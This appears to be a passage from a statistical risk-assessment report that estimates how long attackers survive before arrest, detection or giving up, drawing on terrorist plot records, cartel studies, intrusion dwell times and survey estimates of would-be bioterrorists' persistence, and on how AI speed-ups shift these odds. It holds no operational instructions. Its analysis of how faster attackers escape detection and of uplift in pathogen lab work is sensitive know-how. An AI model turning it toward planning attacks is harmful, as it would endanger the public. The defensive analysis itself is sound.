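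Suppose that nothing had changed since the Ashcroft guidelines, and that everyone faced a constant hazard of arrest, with a mean time to arrest of 561 days. Among people who began at random times in the last five years of the data, those arrested before the data ended would have lasted only about 360 days on average, so truncation alone would have lowered the average by more than a third. If lifespans varied as widely as they do in the full sample of 346, truncation would have lowered it by about two-thirds. The recorded fall is steeper still, so part of it is probably real, but the table does not show how much.

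Grouping people by when they started makes the shortage of long cases worse. Kaplan selected plots by when they ended, so the sample misses long plots that began near the end of the study but includes long plots that began before 2001. If plots begin at a steady rate, these two effects balance. A group of recent starters also misses long cases, but it has no earlier starters to make up for them.

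The fairest comparison gives every era the same follow-up time. An analyst could count only arrests within two years of the first act, among people who began at least two years before the data closed. This removes the bias but discards much of the information. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* describes the same problem with price-fixing cartels. Harrington and Wei found that almost any combination of risks fitted the data about equally well for cartels formed between 1985 and 2004. They traced this to the missing long cartels by experimenting on older, more complete data. Removing the 43 of 224 cartels that had lasted more than ten years destroyed most of the information, while removing 103 cartels by year of formation made little difference.

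The mix of terrorists also changed between periods. Far-left terrorists, who were prominent in the first period, lasted 1,989 days on average, compared with 672 for the far right and 612 for Islamic extremists. Because the count of days continues after the attack, the average also falls when police stop more plots in advance, even if they are no quicker to find people afterwards. A modeller would have to separate these effects before estimating the trend in the hazard during preparation.

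### Lone actors

*Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) used the same measure and reported that lone actors lasted more than 1,900 days from first preparatory act to arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that a lone attacker's hazard of arrest is about a fifth of a group member's. *The Emergence of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2015) also treated the longer survival of lone actors as a fact that needed explaining.

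The same team later called the relationship spurious. In the longevity study, 36% of lone actors and 36% of group members lasted six months or less, while 27% of lone actors and 25% of group members lasted more than three years. The differences are no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.987), but with only 22 lone actors, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The original gap may have come from a few unusual careers. About 19 of the 314 people in the first analysis (6%) were lone actors, and they were responsible for 65 incidents. In a sample that small, one person who stayed active for seventeen years would add more than 300 days to the average. The 2015 brief also found that lone actors and groups did not differ in how long they planned, which is more useful for modeling a single campaign.

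The label "lone actor" also covers some people who did not act entirely alone. In *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, Smith and colleagues found that 29% of single-person incidents involved at least one recorded meeting, either with undercover officers or with people who did not know what they were helping with. The data on lone actors therefore include some sting operations.

### Whether longer planning causes failure

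The ninth hypothesis in the sequencing study is that longer planning makes a plot more likely to fail. Smith and colleagues tested it on 299 incidents and considered it confirmed (p = 0.001). But the test shows only that the failure rate differs between groups of plots, and nearly all of the difference, as noted above, is between plots planned in twenty days or less and those that took longer.

Short plots are also simpler. Three-quarters of those planned in twenty days or less used the least sophisticated methods, compared with about one in eight of those that took more than 285 days. We can use the published percentages to check how far this difference in sophistication alone could explain the result. The third column of the table applies the overall failure rate for each level of sophistication (21% for the least sophisticated, 53% for the middle level and 49% for the most sophisticated)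 to the mix of attacks in each row. The fourth column does the same for group size.

| Planning time | Actual failure rate | Expected from sophistication alone | Expected from group size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 days | 24% | 28% | 44% |
| 21–95 days | 51% | 41% | 46% |
| 96–285 days | 52% | 41% | 43% |
| 286 days or more | 53% | 46% | 43% |

Differences in sophistication alone account for about 60% of the gap in failure rates between the shortest and longest plots. Group size accounts for none of it, because larger groups planned for longer but failed less often. Planning took over 95 days for 64% of groups of four or more, compared with 44% of single attackers. If anything, ignoring group size understates how much long planning raises the risk of failure.

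Time may account for more than the remaining 40% of the gap. Complex attacks may fail more often partly because they take longer, in which case adjusting for sophistication removes some of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. Without the adjustment, however, the analyst attributes failures caused by difficulty to time. A disorganised group may also take longer and get caught because of its disorganisation, rather than because of the delay. The best comparison would be between attacks of the same kind that took different amounts of time for some unrelated reason, such as a late delivery, but nobody seems to have collected enough cases.

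### Why the lengths of foiled and completed plots do not give a hazard

If plots that police stopped lasted longer on average than plots that reached an attack, that would not show that taking more time raises the chance of arrest. This is true even when the records are perfect and all plots are alike.

Suppose every plot needs exactly twelve months and the risk of arrest is 5% a month. Completed plots all last twelve months, while foiled ones last 5.4 months on average, because an arrest has to come before the attack. Foiled plots are therefore shorter even though the risk comes only from time spent plotting. Their average length is also a poor guide to the monthly risk, since it falls only from 5.9 months to 3.6 months when the risk rises from 1% to 20%.

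If plots instead finish at random times, at a constant rate, comparing the average durations of foiled and completed plots gives no information about the risk of arrest. If the hazard of arrest is 0.09 a month and the rate of completion is 0.0225, foiled and completed plots both last 8.9 months on average, and police stop 80% of all plots. Swapping the two rates leaves both averages at 8.9 months, but police then stop only 20%.

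The correct method is to count, for each month of a plot's life, how many plots were still running and how many of those the police stopped. If 60 plots reach their fourth month and police stop three that month, the exit probability for that month is 5%. Plots that reach an attack drop out of later counts without being recorded as arrests. This method takes more work than comparing two averages because the analyst needs the actual end date of every plot. For foiled plots, the sequencing study measures planning time up to the planned date of the attack, so its planning times can't be used in this way.

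### What price-fixing cartels add

Researchers on cartels face a harder version of the problem because they see almost no cases except those that the authorities caught. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimated that federal authorities have at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. The estimate used only the durations of detected conspiracies and a model in which cartels begin at random and end at a constant rate. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applied the method to the European Union and got about 13%. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) got 10.7%.

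The 15% a year is only an upper bound on the chance of being caught, because a cartel can also collapse by itself, as a plot can fizzle out, and the method cannot distinguish this from detection. Suppose that every cartel faces the same constant hazards of collapse and detection. At any age, the same fraction of the cartels still running is then detected, so the detected ones have the same average duration as all the others. Harrington and Wei show that this average can be used to estimate how fast cartels end for any reason, but not what share of them the authorities catch. A death rate of 15% a year is equally consistent with the authorities catching nearly every cartel and with their catching almost none. Harrington and Wei list several studies, including one of Harrington's own, that nevertheless used the 15% as the chance of being caught.

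Differences between cartels also bias the average lifespan observed among those caught. If some cartels are easier to detect than others, the easy ones are over-represented and have shorter lives, so the observed average is too short. If some collapse sooner than others, the fragile ones tend to disappear before anyone finds them, so the observed average is too long. For American cartels formed between 1960 and 1985, Harrington and Wei estimated that the average for detected cartels could be as much as 10% too long or 15% too short. They put the annual probability that a cartel ends, for any reason, at 17%.

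The rate itself does not apply to terrorist plots, which end several times faster, but Harrington and Wei suggest that the analysis could apply to other illegal conspiracies. It is particularly helpful in accounting for the plots missing from Kaplan's sample. If all plots, including those later abandoned, face the same constant rates of arrest, completion and abandonment, the three rates must add up to 1 divided by the average length of the recorded plots, 0.74 years, or 1.35 a year. Arrests are four times as common as attacks, so the hazard of arrest is at most 1.08 a year, and it is lower if many plots are abandoned.

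The survival probability depends on the total exit hazard, which can be estimated much more precisely. The total equals 1.35 minus the rate of completion, which can be no higher than 0.27, so it lies between 1.08 and 1.35 a year, however many plots fizzled out. In the earlier example with 35 such plots, the hazard of arrest fell to 0.54, but abandonment adds 0.68, for a total of 1.22. Across the full range of possible totals, between 26% and 34% of plots that need a year would last that long, and halving the time needed would multiply the share that last long enough by 1.7 to 2.0.

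This range does not allow for sampling error or for differences between plots. Many people who abandon a plot probably do so in the first few weeks, so the true exit hazard is likely to start higher than the range suggests. Using the range therefore overstates a new group's chance of lasting a year. Early exits affect the success ratio much less, because a group that would have given up in the third week does so whether the work ahead takes six months or twelve.

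## Estimating detection risk from computer intrusions

Court records cover a few dozen plots, with uncertain start dates. Computer intrusions are much more common, and investigators can often use system logs to find the day they began. Companies that investigate intrusions publish yearly statistics on dwell time, the number of days from entry to discovery. A short calculation converts these statistics into a daily hazard of discovery. But discovery does not always mean that an attacker dropped out, because some intruders reveal themselves once they have finished.

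### From dwell times to daily hazards

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the company investigated in 2025 and gives a global median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the distribution behind that median. About 42% of intrusions came to light within a week, 20% after 8 to 30 days, 27% after 31 days to six months, 6% after six months to a year, and 6% later still. (Rounding makes these add up to 101%.)

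If 42% of intrusions are discovered in the first week, 58% are still running at the end. The cumulative hazard for the week is -ln(0.58), or 0.545, and dividing by seven gives a daily hazard of 0.078, or 7.8%. For later time bands, the calculation replaces 0.58 with the share still running at the end of the band divided by the share running at its start.

| Time since entry | Undiscovered at start | Undiscovered at end | Cumulative hazard | Days | Hazard per day |
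|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 100% | 58% | 0.545 | 7 | 0.078 |
| 8–30 days | 58% | 38% | 0.423 | 23 | 0.018 |
| 31 days–6 months | 38% | 12% | 1.153 | 152 | 0.008 |
| 6–12 months | 12% | 6% | 0.693 | 183 | 0.004 |

The last 6% of intrusions fall in a range with no upper limit, so we can't calculate a hazard rate for them. As a check, the other rates imply that half of all intrusions are detected by day 15, close to Mandiant's median of 14 days.

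About one intrusion in eight stays hidden for six months. An analyst who had only the 14-day median might assume a constant hazard of 0.693/14, or 0.050 a day, which predicts one in 8,000. The constant hazard also exaggerates the value of speed. Cutting a 60-day intrusion to 30 days multiplies the chance of staying hidden by 1.26 under the hazards in the table, but by 4.4 under the constant hazard.

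### Why the hazard falls

Much of the fall in the hazard probably comes from mixing different kinds of intruder, as with the careful and careless groups earlier. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a split between criminals seeking immediate impact and spies seeking persistence. Espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days, as did cases of North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities. A constant hazard of 0.006 a day would give that median, and is less than a tenth of the first-week average.

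The risk to any one intruder may rise at first. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models the detection of insiders as a series of stages, so the hazard starts at zero because nobody can be caught before suspicion has passed through the early ones. Across a population of such intruders, the hazard could still fall after the first few days if some of them pass through the stages much faster than others.

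The rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days is weak evidence that detection got worse. Mandiant thinks it likely reflects the number of espionage and North Korean worker cases. Better detection can also lengthen recorded dwell times, because a defender who finds a two-year-old intrusion adds a very long dwell time to the data.

### Discovery after success

In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Extortionists have to contact the victim to get paid, and they usually do so after stealing or locking the data. Counting these discoveries as exits therefore misclassifies successful attacks as failures.

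Excluding ransomware cases does not fully fix this. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that ransomware made up 13% of investigations and that attackers announced the intrusion themselves in 44% of those cases. Those announcements account for about 6% of all investigations, so more than half of the attackers' announcements came from other kinds of intrusion, such as extortion over stolen data.

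An intrusion that the attackers announce should be treated like a plot that reaches an attack. It counts as running until the announcement and then leaves the data without an exit. The hazard of exit in each band is the hazard of discovery multiplied by the share of discoveries that were exits. The published shares cover all dwell times together: 52% internal discovery, 34% notice from an outside party and 14% notice from the attackers. The table assumes these shares are the same in every band.

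| Discoveries counted as exits | Hazard, first week | Hazard, 8–30 days | Hazard, 31 days–6 months | Survival, 60 days | Survival, 30 days | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 30% | 38% | 1.26 |
| Internal and outside party | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 36% | 44% | 1.22 |
| Internal only | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 54% | 60% | 1.13 |

Attackers' announcements may well come early, but the assumption of equal shares matters little here. If all the announcements came in the first week, the hazard in the second row would be 0.052 for that week, and 46% of intrusions would last 30 days instead of 44%.

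Notices from outside parties are harder to classify. A warning from a security agency may arrive in time to stop the intruder, but a call from someone who has seen the stolen data for sale comes too late. Intrusions reported by outside parties had a median dwell time of 25 days, compared with about 9 for those discovered internally, but a long dwell time does not show which kind of notice the victim received. An analyst without case files can use the second and third rows as a range.

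The analyst also needs to check internal discoveries and exclude those that the attack's success caused. For example, an employee finding the servers locked may count as an internal discovery, although the attack has succeeded. Discoveries that only came after the success are still useful. An alert on day 100 is good evidence about the hazard even if a spy had copied everything of value by day 5, because the intruder was exposed to detection for 100 days and the success did not cause the alert.

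### Intrusions missing from the data

Mandiant can measure only intrusions that somebody found and asked it to investigate. Its data leave out intrusions that nobody ever finds, and probably many that automatic defences or a company's own staff stop at once. The table adds invented numbers of both kinds to every 100 published cases and again treats all discoveries as exits.

| Sample | Hazard, first week | Hazard, 8–30 days | Hazard, 31 days–6 months |
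|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Add 50 that nobody ever finds | 0.047 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Add 100 that defenders stop on the first day | 0.177 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

Counting the intrusions that nobody finds would lower the hazard in every band, especially the later ones, because undetected intrusions make up a growing share of those still running. Counting the intrusions that are stopped quickly would raise only the first-week figure. The published hazards for long intrusions are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and hazards that are too high overstate how much patient attackers gain from speed. As with price-fixing cartels, we cannot tell from the durations of discovered cases how many stay hidden.

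Some start dates are also missing. Intrusions involving one stealthy piece of malware lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days. When the logs don't go back to the initial entry, investigators may know only the minimum time the intruder was inside. If they record the earliest surviving trace as the start, the recorded dwell time will be too short and the estimated hazard too high.

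Dwell time also excludes the preparation before entry, which, as Zhang notes, may leave few or no traces. The victim's defenders can hardly detect work done outside their systems, so applying the first-week hazard to those weeks would be a serious error. Mandiant reports that AI has made attackers more productive, especially in early phases such as researching targets and writing malware. Much of the time saved may therefore come from a period to which this hazard does not apply.

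### Barriers and repeated attempts

Dwell times describe an intrusion as a whole. An analyst can apply them to layered defences by using the hazards they imply as the detection rate λ in Lohn's formula, exp(-λτn), where n is the number of barriers and τ is the time each one takes.

Suppose an intruder must pass five barriers that take ten days each. With a constant hazard of 0.05 a day, which matches Mandiant's median, 8% of intruders get through. With the hazard of 0.006 a day implied by the median for spies, about three-quarters do. The same defences can therefore work much better against one kind of intruder than another, and a single λ taken from the overall median doesn't describe either kind.

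Lohn also calculates the chance that at least one of N independent attackers gets through, which is 1 - (1 - S)^N. With λ at 0.05 a day and ten days per barrier, keeping that chance below 10% takes 5 barriers against one attacker, 10 against ten and 14 against a hundred. Lohn finds this slow growth encouraging. The number of barriers required grows much faster with speed. In this example, one attacker who works twice as fast requires 10 barriers, the same number as ten attackers at the original speed.

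An intruder may try again after the defender expels them. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) models this case for an attack on a power company. Each hour, the intruder advances, stays in place or is detected, and detection sends them back to the beginning. Only about 4% of attempts reach the goal undetected, but an intruder with enough time is highly likely to succeed. The inputs are rough because they come from published research and expert judgement.

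With a 4% chance of success per attempt, an intruder needs 25 attempts on average and has a 34% chance of succeeding within ten. If all the risk of detection depends on time spent inside, working twice as fast raises the chance per attempt to 20%, the square root of 4%. The average falls to five attempts, and the chance of succeeding within ten rises to 89%. For attackers who can retry freely, the hazard estimated from dwell times applies to a single attempt rather than the whole campaign, which ends only when the attackers give up, the authorities arrest them or the defender closes off every way in.

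### When defenders speed up too

With a constant hazard, survival stays the same if detection speeds up as much as the attackers do, but the number of successful attacks can still rise. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats software vulnerabilities as a queue. New ones arrive, and each leaves when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. An "AI amplification factor" of four speeds up either both sides or the attack side alone.

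| Case | New vulnerabilities per unit of time | Patching capacity | Exploits reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 |
| AI on the attack side only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 |

With AI on both sides, the backlog of open vulnerabilities looks the same as before, but exploits are four times as frequent. The paper's introduction describes this increase as faster than linear, but in the example it is exactly linear, because each vulnerability is as likely to end in an exploit as before and four times as many appear in the same period. This result assumes that AI also makes vulnerabilities appear faster. In an assessment, equal acceleration can therefore leave S unchanged while the number of campaigns grows.

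The reported exploit counts seem too low. When the backlog is steady, vulnerabilities leave as fast as they arrive, so if 20 arrive and at most 2.5 can be patched, at least 17.5 must end in exploits. This doesn't affect the conclusion about equal scaling, because multiplying every rate by four is the same as changing the unit of time.

The parts of a defence rarely speed up equally. A computer may raise an alert four times as fast while people still take just as long to approve a shutdown. The table applies the earlier response-lag formula, S = exp(-h(T - L)), to a ten-day intrusion with a detection hazard of 0.1 per day and a two-day response.

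| Speed of attack and detection | Survival if response still takes two days | Survival if response speeds up equally |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 45% |
| 2 times | 55% | 45% |
| 4 times | 82% | 45% |
| 5 times | 100% | 45% |

In the last row, the intrusion takes two days, so even instant detection comes too late to stop it. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) includes a delay before mitigation in its model of defence for the same reason.

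*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) finds a similar bottleneck when vulnerabilities attract a growing crowd of attackers. The expected number of exploits per vulnerability stays finite only if the crowd's growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover vulnerabilities and their spare patching capacity. In one example, AI improves attackers and defenders by the same factor, and patching keeps up but discovery falls behind. The expected number of exploits then becomes infinite, because a few vulnerabilities stay open for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of exploits. The paper also shows that, for a fixed total of discovery and patching rates, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity.

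Two recent figures on the speed of attacks are easy to misuse because they measure the time to a first attempt or a first success, which may be a small part of T. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which hundreds of AI agents first broke in after less than four hours and went on to compromise at least 440 systems in 48 countries. In the laboratory runs of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), AI models made their first attempt after about 30 seconds, but the paper warns against treating this figure as universal.

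A large speed-up in one phase of an intrusion can have little effect on survival. Mandiant's most quoted figure is the median time criminal groups take to hand off access to a second group after breaking in, which fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That phase became more than a thousand times faster, but at the first-week hazard of 0.078 a day, saving eight hours multiplies survival by only 1.03. The change matters more to a defender who could have responded within those eight hours and now has no chance to do so before the second group arrives.

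Evidence on defenders' speed is thinner. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that the AI company Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct an incident in hours instead of days, but notes that there is no common measure of attackers' and defenders' speed. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so its dwell times are best used as a baseline from before most of this acceleration.

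From that baseline, an analyst can at least calculate how much faster detection would have to become to offset faster attackers. An intrusion that needs 30 days has a 44% chance of surviving if internal and outside discoveries both count as exits. Doubling the attackers' speed raises this to 55% if detection doesn't improve. If the hazard falls because each intruder becomes harder to find with time, a 40% increase in the detection rate on every day would return survival to 44%, since the shorter intrusion still includes the early days, when the risk is highest. If the hazard falls because intruders differ and each has a constant hazard, the detection rate has to double.

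## Estimating how many attackers give up or defect

People who quietly abandon a plan rarely leave a trace, unlike arrests, which leave court records, or intrusions, which leave logs, so estimates of abandonment depend heavily on judgement. The most detailed public estimate is in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. Righetti estimates how long lone actors who want to cause an epidemic would keep working on it.

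### Half drop out with each doubling

The estimates start from people willing to spend at least one month on the project.

| Time | Share willing to spend at least this long | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | – |
| 3 months | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 months | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1–20% |

The figures follow a simple rule: each time the number of months doubles, half of the people drop out. (At one point the text gives 32% as the share who go on from one and a half months to three. That is a doubling, so the rule gives 50%.) With t in months, and t at least 1, the rule is

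S(t) = 1/t

The hazard is the rate at which S falls, 1/t², divided by S, which gives h(t) = 1/t. Half of the attackers who have spent one month stop during the second, but only one in twelve of those who have spent eleven months stop during the twelfth. The cumulative hazard from month one to month T is ln T.

Dividing the required duration by k multiplies the share of attackers who last by exactly k, as long as the new duration is at least a month. Halving the time therefore doubles the number who finish, whether the work would have taken four months or two years. The gain in percentage points is larger for short projects. Cutting six months to three adds 17 points, while cutting 24 months to 12 adds four.

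A constant hazard that left the same 8% at twelve months would leave 32% at six, so halving the time would multiply the number who last by almost four. The percentage gain from saving a month also depends on the length of the project, which it would not under a constant hazard. Cutting twelve months to eleven raises the number who last by 9%, and cutting three months to two raises it by 50%.

Righetti allows for other rates of decline by replacing 1/t with 1/t^a, where a is between 0.5 and 1.55. Halving the time then multiplies the share of attackers who last by 2^a, which is between 1.4 and 2.9.

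The earlier formula for attackers whose constant hazards vary widely, 1/(1 + H), gives almost the same curve as the 1/t rule once H is large, so the falling hazard does not show that any attacker becomes more determined with time. The median, two months, is a better summary of this curve than the mean, which grows without limit as the tail is extended.

### Where the figures come from

Righetti combined four kinds of evidence. The table shows the main estimates and, for each, the increase in the number of attackers who would last to the end if a year's work took six months instead.

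| Evidence | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Increase, 12 months cut to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 46% | 38% | 23% | 8% | 1.7 |
| 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives | 67% | 33% | 7% | 7% | 4.7 |
| Survey, figures in the main text | 35% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 3.0 |
| Survey, experts' figures in the appendix | 50% | 20% | 8% | – | 2.5 |
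| Survey, forecasters' figures in the appendix | 50% | 25% | 8% | – | 3.1 |
| New Year's resolutions | 65% | 49% | 48% | – | 1.0 |

The plots come from case studies in which the researcher Rose Hadshar judged how many months each plot took. Many ended in arrest, as Righetti notes, so their durations understate how long the plotters were willing to continue. The same is true of plots that reached an attack, because the plotters might have worked for another year if necessary. A better estimate would treat both arrests and attacks as censoring. As in Kaplan's sample, plots that were abandoned early are probably missing, which makes plotters look more persistent than they are. With 13 cases, each plot accounts for about eight percentage points of the result.

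For the second kind of evidence, Righetti used records of how lone attackers prepared and judged how much effort each activity represented. About 80% did something that took little effort, 40% did something that took more, and 20% did something that took still more. Righetti tentatively matched these levels to one, two and four months, which produces the halving rule. If the levels had been one, two and three months, the same percentages would have given a constant hazard, and one person in 2,048 would last a year instead of one in twelve. A more basic problem is that skipping an activity such as firearms training is not the same as giving up, because the attacker may simply not have needed it.

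*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Righetti reports different answers from this survey in his main text and his appendix, and doesn't explain the difference. After six months, both sets of answers fall faster than the rule does. In the main-text figures, five times as many attackers would last through a one-year project as through a two-year one.

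The everyday comparisons are the weakest evidence. Besides New Year's resolutions, they include dieting studies, gym membership and online courses. None of these activities carries a risk of prison, and people who break a diet can resume it the next day. Righetti uses these figures only as a sanity check. They show that many people abandon demanding projects within months, but we can't infer from them whether 5% or 25% of would-be attackers would last a year.

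Righetti reports that curves of the form 1/t^a fit all the sets of estimates fairly well, but each set has only three or four points, so many other curves would too. A constant hazard of 0.16 a month fits the survey's main-text figures as well as the best curve of Righetti's form (R² is 0.98 for both). A factor of two is a reasonable central estimate for halving a year's work, but most of the evidence about attackers suggests a somewhat larger factor.

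Some of that extra may come from arrests, which could then be counted twice. The hazard of arrest calculated earlier from Kaplan's plots was about 0.09 a month. If the perseverance curve describes only giving up, an analyst should multiply it by the chance of avoiding arrest. After that adjustment, 11% of people who have already spent a month last to the end of six months and 3% last to the end of a year, a ratio of 3.4. If the curve already includes arrests, as the case studies do, it needs no adjustment and the ratio is 2.0. Righetti's curve mixes the two, so the analyst should report both results.

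### When success depends on time spent

The earlier calculations used a fixed duration and chance of technical success for each campaign. Righetti's approach is more realistic for amateurs, who may try repeatedly and improve with practice. In the survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of completing the laboratory work was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Individual estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude.

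The next table applies these success rates and the 1/t rule to 12,000 graduates who would each spend at least a month. It assumes that the success rate rises in steps at three, six and twelve months and then stays at 7%. In the last column, everyone works twice as fast.

| When they would stop | People | Successes now | Successes at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1.5 months | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
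| 1.5–3 months | 4,000 | 0 | 32 |
| 3–6 months | 2,000 | 16 | 70 |
| 6–12 months | 1,000 | 35 | 70 |
| After 12 months | 1,000 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 12,000 | 121 | 242 |

About 1% succeed now, which matches Righetti's overall estimate for science graduates. People who would last at least six months account for 87% of the successes, although they are a sixth of the group. Doubling the speed doubles the number of successes, as the 1/t rule predicts.

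Righetti infers that AI would probably have to speed up novices substantially within three to six months to make a large difference, because most of them would stop during that period. On Righetti's curve, however, two-thirds stop before three months and only a sixth stop between three and six. The table partly supports the inference, since 86 of the 121 extra successes come from people who would have stopped before six months.

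But a tool could have a large relative effect without helping those people. If it doubled the success rate only for attackers who last a year, from 7% to 14%, total successes would rise by 58%, from 121 to 191. Doubling the rate only for those who stop between three and six months would add just 16 successes.

The inference is much stronger for a large absolute increase. One of Righetti's thresholds of concern is an extra 10% of science graduates succeeding, which here means 1,200 more people. Only 1,000 last a year, so help that took a year to work could not reach this threshold. If the tool helped only the 2,000 who last at least six months, 65% of them would have to succeed. If it helped everyone who lasts at least three months, 33% would have to succeed. Whether help has to work quickly therefore depends on whether the assessment's threshold is a doubling from 1% to 2% or a rise from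 1% to 11%.

The table also assumes that people who quit are as skilled as people who persist. If those who stop after three months are less skilled, they will gain less from faster work, and the total will rise but not double. Righetti notes that biologists with doctorates may persist longer because they expect to succeed, but uses the same curve for everyone.

### Months or attempts

A more important assumption is that people decide in advance how many months to spend and don't change their minds based on what happens. Righetti gives a simplified example with ten people. Eight would each spend one month, enough for a single attempt with a 10% chance of success. The other two would each spend three months and make three attempts, with a 50% chance of success overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.8. If AI lets everyone make three attempts in a month, all ten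 have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to five.

Suppose instead that the eight would quit after their first failure, even if it came on the tenth day. Working faster would then only make that failure come sooner, and the expected number would stay at 1.8. Discouragement probably depends on both time and failures, so the true figure would be in between. In either case, help that made the first attempt more likely to work would be valuable.

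A trial with novices in a real laboratory provides some evidence on whether AI keeps people from dropping out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without AI models for eight weeks. Of the 76 who had only the internet, 12 dropped out or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of the 77 who also had AI. AI made no visible difference to dropping out, though the sample is too small to rule out a change of ten percentage points in either direction. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration.

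These participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a timetable and a known end date, and they weren't planning a crime. Their 16% dropout rate is therefore probably much lower than that of people working alone. The AI models dated from mid-2025 and were far weaker than current ones.

The trial also illustrates that speeding up one task may not shorten the whole project. Participants with AI finished one of the main tasks about six days sooner on average, but they did not complete the whole sequence significantly sooner or more often. The success rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without.

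Forecasters had expected quite different results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results, and the median prediction was 27% with AI and 12% without. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 16% and 8%, while virologists predicted 40% and 30%. This was a separate survey about a shorter and easier set of tasks, so it does not show that the 0.8%, 3.5% and 7% are wrong, but it does give a reason to distrust their level. If all three were double the true values, the number of successes in the table would halve, but doubling the speed would still double it. An error in how steeply success rises with time would be more serious, because it would change which people benefit.

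### How secrets leak as groups grow

A lone actor can give up but has no partner who might defect. In a group, any member may leak the plan, by accident or on purpose, and the risk grows with the number of people who know. Grimes gives everyone who knows a secret the same small yearly chance, p, of exposing it. (Here p is not the chance of technical success.) When p is small, the chance that N people keep the secret for t years is close to exp(-pNt), so doubling either the number of people or the time squares that chance.

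Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the FBI's unsound forensic work, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. For each, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the scandal came to light.

| Secret | People counted | Years | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
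|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, 10,000 people have a 66% chance of keeping a secret for ten years, and 100,000 have less than a 2% chance. The conclusion that very large conspiracies soon fail does not depend on a precise rate.

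The rate is useless for a small group of attackers, because it implies that a cell of five would expose itself about once in 49,000 years at the lowest rate and once in 800 years at the highest. Real attackers are far less discreet. Righetti cites studies in which 21% to 26% of lone attackers told others specific details of their plans, and another in which 76% revealed something.

Critics have found problems with the estimates even for large institutions. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are too few, that the numbers of people are guesses, and that none of the groups had only 10 or 20 members. The first objection is supported by the fact that, with a constant hazard, a single exposure date is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of about 150. Robbins also identified the calculus error that Grimes's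 correction fixed.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes two objections to Grimes's estimate. Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, so the rate may be too high. If nine similar secrets stayed hidden just as long for every one that came out, the rate would be about a tenth as large. But Grimes also counted whole workforces, including many people who knew nothing, so the rate may be too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about the surveillance, it would be about a hundred times as large. Grimes considered the first bias and argued that the generous headcounts outweigh it. That seems plausible for these cases but is hard to check.

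Hagen also disputes the assumption that any leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Several people disclosed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but they had little effect because they lacked the proof he brought. Peter Buxtun had to try repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study. A model of attackers should therefore multiply the rate of leaks by the chance that a leak leads someone to stop the campaign. If members leak at a rate of 0.04 a month and one leak in four has this effect, the hazard of exit is 0.01 a month. Grimes calibrated the model on leaks that worked, so its rate already includes this step, and applying the reduction to that rate would count it twice.

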